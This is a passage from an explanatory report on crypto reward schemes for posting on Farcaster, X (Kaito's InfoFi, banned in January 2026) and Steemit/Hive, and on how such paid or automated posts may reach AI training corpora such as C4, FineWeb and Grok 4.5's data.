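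Likes and reposts are a poor measure of quality because, as the researchers acknowledge, they depend on the author's connections, the time of posting and current trends. Four weeks may also be too short for a careful post to attract readers, and Farcaster's users are unusually interested in cryptocurrency. Mancino and colleagues labelled Steemit posts for quality separately from their earnings, but Yang and colleagues had no such labels. Yang's team found that rewards seldom increased likes and reposts per post, but the accuracy of the posts could have changed without affecting these figures.

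### Two bots and a published formula

Some of these tips had little to do with readers' opinions. Two bot accounts sent 92.4% of HIGHER tips, paying out tiny amounts when people replied to posts or took part in lotteries. 80% of recipients got less than five cents in total. Such small sums probably didn't cause much extra posting. People got them for being active, and some were probably already posting more than usual.

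MOXIE's problem was that everyone knew what earned points. Airstack's *Social Capital Value and Social Capital Scores* describes the published scores on which rewards were based. These scores could only go up, because no behaviour counted against a user. Users could add boosts, including one labelled "TVL", a common abbreviation for the total value someone has locked up. In October 2024 Airstack stopped counting follows from accounts that had been inactive for 60 days, but a spammer could get around that by using each account every few weeks.

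Yang and colleagues think MOXIE's open formula helped strategic users take most of the rewards. They measure how unequally rewards were distributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one person receives everything. It was 0.92 for MOXIE and 0.86 for the official USDC reward, whose formula is hidden. In an average week, 7.6% of MOXIE's recipients were new, compared with 48% for the official reward.

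Secrecy may explain little of these differences. MOXIE's formula also favoured people who locked up tokens, which would concentrate rewards among the wealthy even if the formula had been secret. Farcaster capped its weekly payment at $300, which makes payments more equal under any formula. DEGEN had a Gini coefficient of 0.84, lower than MOXIE's or Farcaster's, even though users knew how its nominations worked. The share of new recipients also falls as a scheme ages. DEGEN's fell from 59% at the peak in April 2024 to about 16% by June and July.

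The case for hiding a formula depends more on how easily people can exploit a public one. The developers of both DEGEN and MOXIE reported farming, in which groups of users pass rewards among themselves. Another team ended its FARTHER token's rewards in August 2024 because too many people were farming the token and selling it at once. With a secret formula, farmers have to find out what pays by trial and error, but honest users can't check whether the formula is fair or why it lowered their scores. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues suggest changing the formula regularly, testing it against attackers, and keeping parts of it secret while letting outsiders audit the rest.

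### Spam labels and account scores

Farcaster's main app, then called Warpcast, used a secret model to label accounts by how likely they were to behave like spammers. When the company published the labels in early 2025, Pichi calculated that about 91% of active users had a spam label. That figure includes both likely and possible spammers. On 30 January, the model rated 242,780 accounts as likely spammers, about half of those labelled, 198,138 as possible spammers, and 43,778 as unlikely to be spammers.

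According to *Warpcast Spam Labels and Starfish*, a post about correcting the labels, the worst label barred users from the official rewards. The app also showed labelled users' posts to fewer people. Yang and colleagues did not match users on these labels, so some of the official reward's apparent effect on likes could come from this difference in visibility.

The Warpcast team defined spam as behaviour that deliberately triggers notifications, benefits the author and annoys the recipients. Its examples included generic chatbot replies and following accounts in bulk. This definition makes sense for an app that wants to keep its users, but it has little to do with whether posts are true. If the wallet thief posted calm, well-written advice from forty accounts and tagged nobody, the posts might not count as spam.

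People also tried to work out the hidden rules. Pichi studied accounts at the top of several public rankings and advised readers to post mostly original material and avoid tagging strangers. Pichi also told non-native English speakers to stop using ChatGPT to correct their writing, because readers might take them for bots. Pichi said there were many false positives and was preparing to report 36 of them. One reader pointed out that people could also get around a bad label by buying an account with a good one.

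Neynar, the company that took over Farcaster in 2026, has its own hidden score for accounts. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5 (Neynar, 2025). Neynar trained the model that assigns it on accounts that already had scores, using public activity and blockchain records but not opinions about what people wrote. It updates most scores weekly, and those of accounts less than 30 days old hourly. Some apps use the score to decide who receives tokens.

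Neynar checks the model by how closely it reproduces the scores in its training data, so the check can't show whether those scores were right. When Neynar retrained the model, about 30% of accounts were due to have their scores fall by at least 0.1, so an app with a fixed cutoff could suddenly exclude people whose behavior hadn't changed.

A developer building a corpus could use these scores to leave out posts from low-scoring accounts. Neynar's *Experimental Features* page describes a filter that removes replies, likes, reposts and follows from such accounts, but it is off by default.

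### Proof of personhood

The labels and the score don't measure whether an account belongs to a human. Neynar gives high scores to some bots that it considers useful and low scores to some people. A proof-of-personhood check is meant to establish that a real person is behind an account and, ideally, that the same person isn't behind many others. Some checks scan people's eyes, while others collect evidence from services the person already uses.

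Even finding a reliable sample of humans on Farcaster has been difficult. The software team bleu, which had a grant to detect Sybil accounts there, found too many mistakes in an existing set of accounts labelled as human. It then kept only users with an ENS name, a readable name that people pay to attach to an Ethereum address, but bots remained. The team planned to ask users to report suspicious accounts and to consider Gitcoin stamps, credentials that people collect by proving, for example, that they control accounts elsewhere.

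A strong check would help most against false agreement, since the thief could verify only one of the forty accounts. It would help less with quality, since a verified person can still post chatbot text or accept money to recommend a fake wallet. Honest users would give up time and some privacy, and people who can't complete the check would lose access. Some people would also sell their verified accounts.

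### A new owner

Yang and colleagues found that daily use of Farcaster peaked at 73,180 accounts in July 2024 and then settled at around 42,000, less than 5% of valid accounts. Fortune (2026) described the audience as "an army of bots" and a small group of venture capitalists. Dan Romero, a co-founder, said he would return the $180 million the company had raised from investors.

According to Bankless' *Farcaster Decentralized Social Network Bought by Ecosystem Developer Neynar*, the January 2026 takeover also included Clanker, a bot that creates a cryptocurrency when a user tags it in a post with a name and description for the coin. People had used Clanker to create 280,678 coins by June 2025. Posts that launch or promote these coins can make money for their authors even without a reward scheme.

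The DEGEN scheme had already ended in the summer of 2024, and the MOXIE scheme in January 2025. Rish and Manan said there would be no immediate product changes and denied rumours that the app, the protocol or Clanker would close. Neynar now controls both the main app and the hidden score, so it can influence who gets other apps' tokens and decide whether Farcaster's own weekly payments continue.

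## Kaito on X: paid posting and how its owner stopped it

Neynar has a lot of influence over Farcaster, but it can't stop outsiders from reading the posts and paying people for them. X has much more control because outside apps normally read its posts through an API, an interface that X can switch off for any customer. For about a year, several crypto companies used the API to run programmes that rewarded people for posting on X. The business became known as InfoFi, short for "information finance", and X shut it down in January 2026.

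### How a post earned tokens

Kaito was the largest of these apps. Users connected an X account and a crypto wallet, and Kaito's AI tool selected which of their posts earned points, called Yaps. According to Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter*, an account's standing also depended on how many influential accounts, or "smart followers", it had following it.

Crypto projects that wanted publicity had their own leaderboards on Kaito. One of them was Lombard, whose user guide, *Kaito Yappers*, lists three factors in the scoring: the volume of relevant posts, the engagement they attracted, and their originality and depth. Lumiterra, a crypto game, opened its leaderboard in June 2025 and planned to run it until the game issued its own token. Lumiterra told users that Kaito weighted engagement by reputation, and that a post with too little engagement might earn nothing.

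Users earned income from their points, called Yaps, when Kaito converted them into its own token, KAITO (ForkLog, 2026). Users could also earn tokens or points for promoting particular projects, but they could not be sure what their work would be worth. Shahid (2026) reports in *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects* that when KAITO launched in early 2025, many users were angry to receive far fewer tokens than they had expected.

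A leaderboard with a fixed prize also pushes people to post more. If a project divides $50,000 of tokens in proportion to points, a user with 1% of the points expects $500. If everyone else doubles their points, the user's share falls to about $250 unless they do the same. The project gets more posts for the same money, and X users have to scroll past them.

### Why people automated their replies

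Replies are the easiest posts to automate. A reply can be one sentence long, its subject comes from the post above it, and a reply to a popular account already has an audience. InfoFi apps tracked replies as well as posts. In a made-up example, a careful analysis takes three hours and earns $30 of points, while a chatbot's reply costs a tenth of a cent to produce and earns one cent on average. Five thousand replies would then make a $45 profit with hardly any work, even if most earned nothing.

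People found ways to get the engagement they needed despite Kaito's reputation weighting, under which a new account with no influential followers should have earned little. Four Pillars' *Moneyballing InfoFi* describes spammers who posted AI-written "gm" and "gn" messages (good morning and good night), tagged current reward programmes and paid networks of accounts to engage with them. Shahid reports that bot networks and low-quality farms increasingly dominated the leaderboards. Nobody seems to have published figures comparing earnings from automated replies and careful writing, so the case that automated replies were the cheapest way to earn rests on their low cost and on these reports.

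Before the ban, Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, conceded that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming", and blamed both AI tools and X's own payments to users (blocmates, *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content*). Kaito responded by requiring a minimum reputation to appear on its leaderboards.

### 7.75 million posts in a day

The best-known figure for crypto spam on X comes from Ki Young Ju, head of the blockchain data company CryptoQuant. On 10 January 2026, Ju posted that bots had generated 7,754,367 posts the day before, a rise of 1,224%. Live Bitcoin News' *CryptoQuant Founder Calls Out X for Targeting Crypto Content Over Bots* (2026) reproduces the post. That increase implies an earlier level of about 586,000 posts a day (7,754,367 / 13.24).

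The figure seems to be a count of posts containing the word "crypto", and Ju did not explain how he knew that bots had written them. MEXC's *CryptoQuant CEO Slams X Platform Over Bot Spam Crisis and Crypto Content* (2026) credits the count to "CryptoQuant's Radar tool". But X has its own keyword-counting tool called Radar, according to Social Media Today, and Ju may have used that instead. If so, the comparison may cover very little time, because X's tool graphs only the past three days of activity, according to Ordinal, a social media software company. One unusually quiet day could then make the rise look much bigger. If Ju counted every post with the keyword, the total also includes posts by people.

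The link to InfoFi is even less certain. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* (2026) reports that CryptoQuant attributed the increase to InfoFi. But Ju's own claim, quoted in *Crypto Bots Run Wild as X Cracks Down on the Wrong Users* (Oramas, 2026), is milder. Ju said that "Kaito shares some blame" but that the real problem was that X could not tell bots from humans. Kaito had also been paying people for about a year, so its payments alone don't explain why posts would suddenly increase thirteenfold. A new campaign might explain it, but so might a wave of scams unrelated to InfoFi.

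Ju was also criticising X at the time for showing crypto posts to fewer people. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, replied that crypto users had caused this themselves by using up their daily reach on "gm" replies. Ju and Bier both thought crypto users were seeing a lot of worthless posts.

### The ban

On 15 January Bier announced that X would no longer allow apps that reward users for posting, and that it had already revoked their API access. He blamed the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", and offered to help their developers move to the rival networks Threads and Bluesky. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi crypto* (2026), published later that morning, reported that KAITO had fallen 14.5% to about $0.59. The token had peaked at $2.88 in February 2025.

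Kaito said the same day that it would close Yaps and its paid leaderboards. Its community of "Yappers" on X had 157,000 members. Another InfoFi company, Cookie, shut down its reward programme, Snaps, but kept paying for the API. The Defiant's *The Year of Slop* suggests that the companies had already been talking to X, which gave them time to prepare replacements.

X's *Platform usage guidelines* already barred developers from paying people for posts, replies, likes or follows, in money or in "virtual compensation". Kaito had operated openly anyway, so users depended on X's willingness to enforce the rule.

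Hu's explanation also casts doubt on milder measures. Kaito had tried stricter eligibility, higher thresholds and filters based on social and blockchain activity, but Hu said that low quality and spam "largely remained across the broader crypto space". Hu partly blamed changes in X's algorithm and rival apps with looser rules or none. If one app raised its standards, spammers could keep earning from another, but all the apps depended on X for access.

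### What happened afterwards

Bier predicted that X would improve once the bots realised nobody was paying them. No public measurement seems to show whether it did. X makes this difficult to measure, since its guidelines forbid developers to use the API to count total posts or, with limited exceptions, to measure spam. Researchers also need X's written permission to publish findings about behaviour that breaks its rules. Researchers studying certain risks have a separate route under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

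A simple comparison of crypto posts before and after the ban would be hard to interpret, because the number of posts could have fallen without the ban. In The Defiant's *It's Not Just Crypto Twitter That's Dead* (2026), the data company Santiment reports that mentions of cryptocurrency on social media fell as small investors lost interest.

Kaito replaced Yaps with Kaito Studio, in which brands choose creators who meet set criteria. Hu planned to extend it to YouTube and TikTok, and to subjects such as finance and AI. Some paid promotion has therefore moved to other sites, but the offer of payment is no longer open to everyone who connects an account. A brand that picks its own creators has more reason to check what they write, though it will still want favourable posts.

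### X's own payments

X itself has paid users for popular posts since July 2023. To qualify, a user needed a Premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers and 5 million views over three months (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*). Kaito initially required far less of its users, although its reputation rules later narrowed the gap.

InfoFi apps paid for attention to particular crypto projects, while X paid for views on any subject. In *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (January 2026), X announced that payments would now depend on how often Premium users saw a post in their home feed, and that it had more than doubled the money available. This should make replies less profitable, because people mostly read them under the original post. X also offered $1 million for the top article of at least 1,000 words, judged mainly by the same count of views.

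X has more reason than Kaito's clients to care about quality, because it loses money if spam drives away subscribers and advertisers. Even so, it spent years paying for posts that annoyed people. Roytburg (2026) interviewed Robby Lefkowitz for *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*. Lefkowitz typically made $3,000 to $10,000 a month from X and said he stood by about 80% of his posts. Indicator's *X tries to undo its monetization mess* reports that Bier shared internal data in mid-2026 suggesting that the highest-paid creators were bad for the platform. In March, X's owner, Elon Musk, had paused Bier's plan to favour views from a user's own country.

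*X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* (Moon, 2026) reports that X retired this programme after 7 September. Its replacement is meant to reward "original, high-quality content" and exclude people who copy others or provoke them for views. In November X added cash bonuses for invited video creators, according to *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026). It is too early to tell whether either change has improved what people post.

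### Who can cut off the money

Nobody could have stopped paid posting on Steem or Hive the way Bier did on X, because the rewards are part of the software. Changing them, as Steem did in 2019, requires an upgrade that the elected witnesses adopt. On Farcaster, anyone who runs a hub could keep paying people to post even if others tried to stop it.

Hu said that after discussions with X, Kaito had accepted that "a fully permissionless distribution system" was no longer viable. Unchained's *X Bans Incentivized Posting Apps, Prompting Shakeup in Crypto Engagement Platforms* describes the ban as a "long-awaited move" against spam that many traders and creators welcomed. But the power to impose such a ban also lets X decide who may pay whom, and X banned outside payments while continuing to make its own.

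Bier announced only the end of the payers' API access, so posts written for Yaps before 15 January could stay online unless someone removed them.

### Training Grok on posts from X

X's *Restricted use cases* exempts Grok from the company's ban on training large models on its posts. Grok is the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, since renamed SpacexAI. ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026) also recorded wording in X's terms of service, on 1 October, that gave X the right to train AI models on what users post. Users can opt out of training, but in 2024 Windows Central found that X had opted them in by default. Someone running a thousand reply bots has little reason to opt out, so opt-outs probably remove a larger share of the posts by people who care about their privacy than of the posts by bots.

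For a long time xAI disclosed little about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored the company zero for explaining how it acquired the data. In late 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their datasets (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

European law then required a summary of Grok 4.5's training data. In July 2026, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts" as part of the pretraining text. The August version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names X posts specifically. The company trained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. It collected the data no later than June 2026, so the data could include posts from the height of InfoFi.

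SpacexAI says it filtered the data for quality and safety and excluded posts by users who had opted out. The summary also mentions deduplication for some of the public datasets. It doesn't state the number of X posts or describe how the filters treated spam or paid promotion.

There is no public evidence that InfoFi spam made Grok worse, or even that much of it got through the filters. Researchers have trained other models on posts from X to see how those posts affect them, but to run the same test on Grok, they would need to know which posts SpacexAI kept for training.

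## From Steemit and Hive into training sets: C4 and the Rafiki model

SpacexAI names X posts among Grok's training data but doesn't say how many. Steemit's share of C4 is easier to estimate, because anyone can download that corpus and researchers have ranked the websites in it. Steemit's posts entered C4 through a general web crawl, without anyone choosing them specifically. On Hive, by contrast, some users want models to learn from their posts, and the team behind INLEO, a Hive front end, says it has trained a chatbot called Rafiki on some of them.

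### Steemit's place in C4

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a copy online and examined its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They counted about 156 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) from 365 million pages.

In 2023 the Washington Post ranked C4's websites using data from the Allen Institute for AI. Two of the newspaper's staff explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* that they first received a list of the 1,000 largest domains. These supplied only 8% of the tokens, so the institute extracted all 15.7 million domains.

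CryptoSlate's *Top AI dataset pulls data from BitcoinTalk, Steemit, and U.S. SEC* reports that Steemit ranked 594th in C4. It gives no token count for Steemit, but it does for sites ranked above and below it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's site ranked 39th with 36 million tokens, and the Bitcointalk forum ranked 780th with 6.1 million. Steemit therefore supplied between 6.1 million and 36 million tokens, or 0.004% to 0.023% of the corpus. Even the lower figure is about 600 times what the average domain supplied.

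*Evaluating Posts on the Steemit Blockchain* (Kapanova, Guidi and colleagues, 2020) found that posts in its 2018 sample averaged 233 words. At that length, Steemit's share of C4 would be about 26,000 to 155,000 posts. This estimate is rough because a saved page can include replies and C4's rules favour longer pages. Even the higher figure is far less than 1% of the 92 million posts and replies that Li, Palanisamy and colleagues extracted from the blockchain.

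The snapshot is older than both Hive and ChatGPT, so C4's Steemit text came from people and fairly simple bots. Much of it dates from the years when vote-selling was thriving. Kapanova and colleagues' topic analysis gives some idea of what that text was about. They used software to sort each year's English posts into nine groups by vocabulary. In both 2017 and 2018, three of the nine groups concerned Steemit, blogging or cryptocurrency. Another group in 2018 consisted mostly of posts by a single account, ADSactly.

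The researchers suggest that people wrote so much about Steemit because newcomers wanted to know how it worked. They conclude that its business model heavily influenced what people posted. That may be right, but they didn't run the same analysis on an unpaid blogging site popular with cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who might have chosen similar subjects without being paid.

The site ipfs.io, which is connected to blockchain, ranked 16th, much higher than Steemit. It is a gateway to IPFS, a system for storing files across many computers. People can use it to share almost anything, including copies of ordinary websites. Neither CryptoSlate nor Dodge and colleagues describe the pages C4 took from it, so its rank is not evidence that C4 contains more paid posts.

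Counting keywords doesn't settle how much cryptocurrency text C4 contains either. In *DLT-Corpus*, Hernandez Cruz, Devine and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of C4 for 361 blockchain terms and found at least one in 51.9% of the documents. Half of C4 is unlikely to be about blockchains, so the list probably includes words with everyday meanings. They had to remove papers about Alzheimer's disease from their own collection because words such as "network" and "protocol" appear in both fields.

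### What simple rules keep

C4's makers cleaned the text with simple rules. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages with any word from a list of obscenities. According to Dodge and colleagues, the snapshot had 1.1 billion English pages before cleaning. The other rules cut this to 395 million, and the word list removed another 30 million, including a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

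A more recent page from Hive shows how these rules would treat paid posts. The many comments on *Hive in an AI World*, an essay by a user called taskmaster4450, include an automatic notice about a badge, tips in tokens called PIZZA and BEER, strings of commands such as "!LOL !DOOK !PGM", and three copies of the same protest about downvotes. C4's rules would delete most of this because the lines have no final punctuation. But they would keep an automated message about a token prize, which begins "It's nice to let you know that your article will take 14th place", because it is a complete sentence and such rules can't distinguish it from something a reader wrote.

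Automated text of this kind did survive in C4. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined ten corpora and found no exact duplicates in C4, but it did find many pages generated from templates. One phone directory had a separate page for each number. Other pages rearranged the same keywords, probably to rank higher in search engines. Some of Steemit's templated bot posts could have survived too, though many were probably too short.

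### Filters that look for good writing

Many developers also use a perplexity filter, which measures how well a small language model predicts a page. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100, and at 1/1,000 it is 1,000. If the model was trained on Wikipedia, pages that resemble Wikipedia have low perplexity, so developers keep the pages with low scores.

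Advertisements can score well too. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, trained a filter of this kind on scientific papers and textbook-style writing, and it let through an advert for online roulette. They think this happens because adverts are usually written politely. They then trained a second model on bad text, consisting of a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages, and combined the two:

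score = 0.7 × *z*(good) − 0.3 × *z*(bad)

Each *z* is the page's perplexity under one of the models, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The filter keeps pages with low scores. Suppose an advert and a set of lecture notes are equally fluent, so both have a *z*(good) of −1. The advert closely resembles spam, so its *z*(bad) is −2 and its score is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1. The notes look unlike spam, so their *z*(bad) is 1 and their score is −0.7 − 0.3 = −1.0. With a cutoff of −0.5, the filter would keep the notes and remove the advert.

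The researchers tried this on 211 million web pages, keeping the 30% with the best scores. Of the pages that a slower, more expensive classifier labelled educational, a filter trained on Wikipedia kept 55%, the researchers' own model of good text kept 71%, and the combination kept 82%. The combination also removed the roulette advert, and the second model added only $1.08 to the computing cost. However, Kim and colleagues didn't count the adverts that got through or train a large model on the filtered text.

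Tweets were the most useful examples of bad text in these tests, so a filter trained this way would tend to reject chatty Steemit posts, whether or not they were honest. The wallet thief's forty recommendations don't read like tweets or typical spam emails, so they might get past the filter more often.

Larger classifiers have a similar weakness. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version limited to pages that a classifier rated as educational. This filtering improves the models trained on the data, but *Organize the Web* (2025) found that matching FineWeb-Edu's mix of subjects and formats, without its page-by-page selection, kept up to 84% of the gain. A filter like this could exclude most of Steemit's personal diaries and contest announcements because of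 the kind of page they are, and might accept a false but well-organised tutorial for the same reason.

The filter for DCLM, another open corpus, worked differently. Copying the filter's mix of subjects and formats brought much less of the benefit, so it must have been selecting pages for something else.

There is good evidence that commercial spam has got past at least some of a large developer's checks. A model's vocabulary is the list of character strings it treats as single tokens, built by software that merges characters that often appear together. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, people who looked through its Chinese vocabulary found that many of the longest entries were phrases from gambling and pornography spam. These phrases must have been very common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. OpenAI may have filtered the model's training text more strictly, so the vocabulary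 doesn't show how much spam GPT-4o learned from. There is also no sign that these phrases came from platforms that pay in cryptocurrency tokens.

### The same post on several websites

The simplest form of deduplication calculates a short code, called a hash, from the full text of each page. Pages with the same code are almost certainly identical. *What's In My Big Data?* used this method to show that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, were duplicates. But changing a single comma changes a page's code, and Hive's front ends change much more of the text than that.

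For example, taskmaster4450's *Hive Can Supplement The Distillation Process* links to a copy of the essay on INLEO. Another copy appears on an explorer site for D.Buzz, a different Hive service, followed by the names of hundreds of users who voted for it. The pages would have different hashes even though they contain the same essay.

Near-duplicate detection compares short sequences of words instead. It divides the number of sequences two pages share by the number of different sequences across both pages. If an essay has 1,000 sequences and a front end adds 600 more by listing voters, the similarity is 1,000 / 1,600, or about 63%. A developer who removes only pages that are at least 80% similar would keep both copies. If the developer applied C4's punctuation rule first, the list of names would probably disappear and the two pages would match. The order of the cleaning steps can therefore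 affect how often a model trains on a post.

Translation gets around both methods. A commenter on a Steem post about AI-generated text describes people who ran Spanish articles through a translator to produce English versions that passed plagiarism checks.

Blocking one website is also a weak way to remove these posts. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, took some domains out of that corpus in 2025 after a legal demand. If it removed Steemit's domain, FineWeb could still contain the same posts from other Steem front ends. It could also contain posts from before the 2020 split through Hive's front ends, because the split copied Steem's history to the new chain. The D.Buzz explorer shares a domain with thousands of unrelated sites on the hosting service Netlify, so removing that domain would remove those sites too.

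A developer could do better by downloading every post from the two blockchains' public ledgers and deleting matching text wherever it appeared in the corpus. This would take more work than blocking a few domains, but would not require knowing every front end. The developer would need to match passages rather than whole pages, and would still miss posts that someone had reworded or translated.

### Missing figures for newer corpora

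C4 is now seven years old, and nobody seems to have published a count of Steemit or Hive pages in FineWeb, DCLM, Dolma or any other recent corpus. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) makes such a count easier because it provides figures on the websites in 96 Common Crawl snapshots and lists of the pages in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX.

Common Crawl publishes a list of the 500 domains with the most pages in a crawl. The list for December 2025 doesn't include Steemit, ipfs.io, INLEO or the two best-known Hive front ends, Hive.blog and PeakD. The lowest-ranked domain on the list had 77,909 pages, so each of these sites had fewer than that, or less than 0.004% of the crawl. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, had 219,054 pages.

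This suggests that no single Hive site is a large source, but the list doesn't show their combined total. It is also a poor guide to a site's size. Common Crawl warns that it tends to collect too little from major sites, because it respects robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. Reddit isn't on the list either, presumably because it restricts crawlers.

Steemit's rank in C4 doesn't show how much of its text is in other corpora, even those built from the same crawls. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* reports that neural networks can often identify which corpus a passage came from, including C4, FineWeb and DCLM. Small differences in cleaning apparently leave recognisable differences in the text. Even if the site had stayed the same, Steemit's share of a newer corpus might be larger or smaller depending on that corpus's filters.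 Outsiders can't check its share of the training data for most commercial models, and Penedo and colleagues note that even the datasets behind open models such as Llama 3 are not public.

### Votes as a filter

A developer can also let readers' choices determine which pages to include, rather than judging the text. In 2019, OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, a score based on users' votes. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue offers a version of C4 limited to pages in OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. This version has about 4.5 million pages, a little over 1% of C4.

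The rule uses votes only to show that somebody found a link interesting. Three karma is enough for that, and in 2019 few people would have tried to manipulate karma to influence a language model. The votes also selected pages elsewhere on the web, whose authors usually earned nothing from the votes.

On Steemit, however, a similar rule would select posts that people had paid to promote. Suppose a developer keeps only posts that earned at least $10. Under the rules of 2018, an author could buy Clara's vote for $7, receive $7.50 as the author's share of the $10 it added, and pass the filter with a profit of 50 cents. The reward pool would cover the cost of the vote, whereas manipulators on a site without rewards would have to pay for votes themselves.

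The developer could count voters and ignore the value of their votes, but then someone could open a few dozen accounts and have them all vote for the same post. Excluding known sellers and suspicious groups of accounts might help, though this becomes harder once people know that votes decide what goes into the corpus.

Some researchers have also used votes to label data. Hernandez Cruz and colleagues took 23,301 headlines and short descriptions from CryptoPanic, a cryptocurrency news site where users mark stories as bullish or bearish, important or funny, and liked or disliked. They excluded stories with few votes, calculated the percentage of each kind of vote, and labelled the top and bottom quarters as positive and negative. They preferred this to labels from a language model because the model could have introduced its own biases. Using percentages stops popular stories from dominating,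 but a group that wanted a coin to look promising could still vote "bullish" together, and the percentages wouldn't show that the votes were coordinated.

Even votes that nobody bought may not reflect what readers think of a post. In the comments on *Hive in an AI World*, one Hive user complains that curators often don't see the posts they vote for because their votes are automatic. This is one person's impression, but it fits the six-second votes that Li and Palanisamy found on Steemit.

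### The case for open data

Some Hive users think AI developers should make much more use of the platform. In *Hive Can Supplement The Distillation Process*, taskmaster4450 argues that a few large companies control both the best models and the social networks that supply them with new text. Other websites now use robots.txt to keep crawlers out. In taskmaster4450's view, the choice is between leaving data with these companies and putting it on networks that anyone can read. Hive is one such network, and small developers can copy its data without asking permission or paying for a licence.

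*Hive in an AI World* also argues that Hive preserves writing better than a company's website does. A company can close its site and take years of writing offline, as happened with MTV News, while more than 100 separate servers hold copies of Hive. The essay points out that Hive adds new text every three seconds. This would suit retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents while answering a question and can use new information without retraining.

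The complaint about closed data has some basis. Hernandez Cruz and colleagues built their corpus partly from 22 million posts about blockchain on X, but those posts end in mid-2023 because X restricted access that May. Researchers can still get newer posts from Hive.

Open data may not weaken the large companies, which can copy Hive as freely as anyone else and also have private data and far more computing power. Small developers still gain, because Hive may be one of the few large social networks whose full history they can use.

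The essay goes too far when it says that Hive "solves this problem" of finding data for models. If all 92 million posts and replies on Steem were as long as the average post in Kapanova and colleagues' 2018 sample, they would total about 21 billion words, or somewhat under 30 billion tokens. Replies are usually shorter, so the real total is probably much lower. Even 30 billion tokens would be 0.2% of FineWeb. Hive has added posts since the split, but not enough to change the comparison much. Hive's text is better suited to answering questions about Hive, or to adding informal writing to a corpus, than to pretraining a large model.

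### How much of it do people write?

Companies increasingly train models on synthetic text, which other models generate, and this works well for subjects with clear right answers, such as mathematics. In the essay, taskmaster4450 argues that more creative subjects still need human writing, and that social networks can supply a mixture of human and synthetic text. The essay is itself such a mixture, because taskmaster4450 credits its paragraph on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, to the chatbot service VeniceAI.

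Other authors are less open about where their text comes from. In *Is it cheating to use AI-generated text in a Steem post?*, Steve Palmer, an IT professional who posts on Steem, suspects that several accounts receiving large upvotes from a single user are publishing AI-written posts every day. He doesn't name them because he can't prove it, and he found the one detection tool he knew of slow and unreliable. The post is undated but discusses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It cites a test in which people could tell whether short passages were machine-written only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

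Palmer thought using AI was acceptable if authors labelled the text and added enough of their own. He suggested treating unlabelled text, gibberish and very frequent posting as abuse. His readers mostly agreed that being honest about using AI mattered more than whether authors used it. But labels would be reliable only if authors admitted to using AI, which might lose them votes.

Some evidence suggests that Hive's voters favour human writing. In *The Reward of Being Authentic*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied Hive around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that rewards for authentic content rose by 2.5%, and that this increased users' contributions on a measure that gave more weight to authentic posts. They call the effect an "authenticity premium".

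The result is encouraging, but the premium is small. A post that would have earned $10 would earn $10.25, and few people would spend two hours writing for an extra 25 cents when a chatbot can produce a post in a minute. Someone who publishes more posts with a chatbot's help could easily make up the difference. The estimate also depends on how accurately the researchers could recognise authentic writing, which is difficult for the reasons Palmer gives. It measures a change in rewards rather than the share of Hive posts written by AI, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for that share.

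### Rafiki 1.0

INLEO's chatbot, Rafiki, puts the open-data idea into practice. The most detailed description of it is *Why You Have to Try Out Rafiki 1.0*, an undated promotional post by the Hive user uyobong. In it, uyobong calls Rafiki the first large language model from the team behind LEO, INLEO's token. Rafiki can discuss general subjects, but it is meant to specialize in LEO and Hive.

According to the post, the team trained Rafiki on everything published by the project's official account, its leader Khaleel Kazi, and LeoStrategy, a related investment project. The team also used a selection of short posts (called Threads), videos and question-and-answer sessions. Most of this material therefore comes from people with a stake in the project's success. That is reasonable for a chatbot that explains how INLEO works, but it is a poor basis for advice on whether to buy LEO.

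People use Rafiki by tagging it in a Thread or replying to one of its earlier messages. It reads the conversation and posts an answer on the blockchain. It can also summarise Hive posts and describe images. The post calls Rafiki "fully on-chain" and explains how its replies reach the blockchain, but not where the model runs or which existing model, if any, the team started from.

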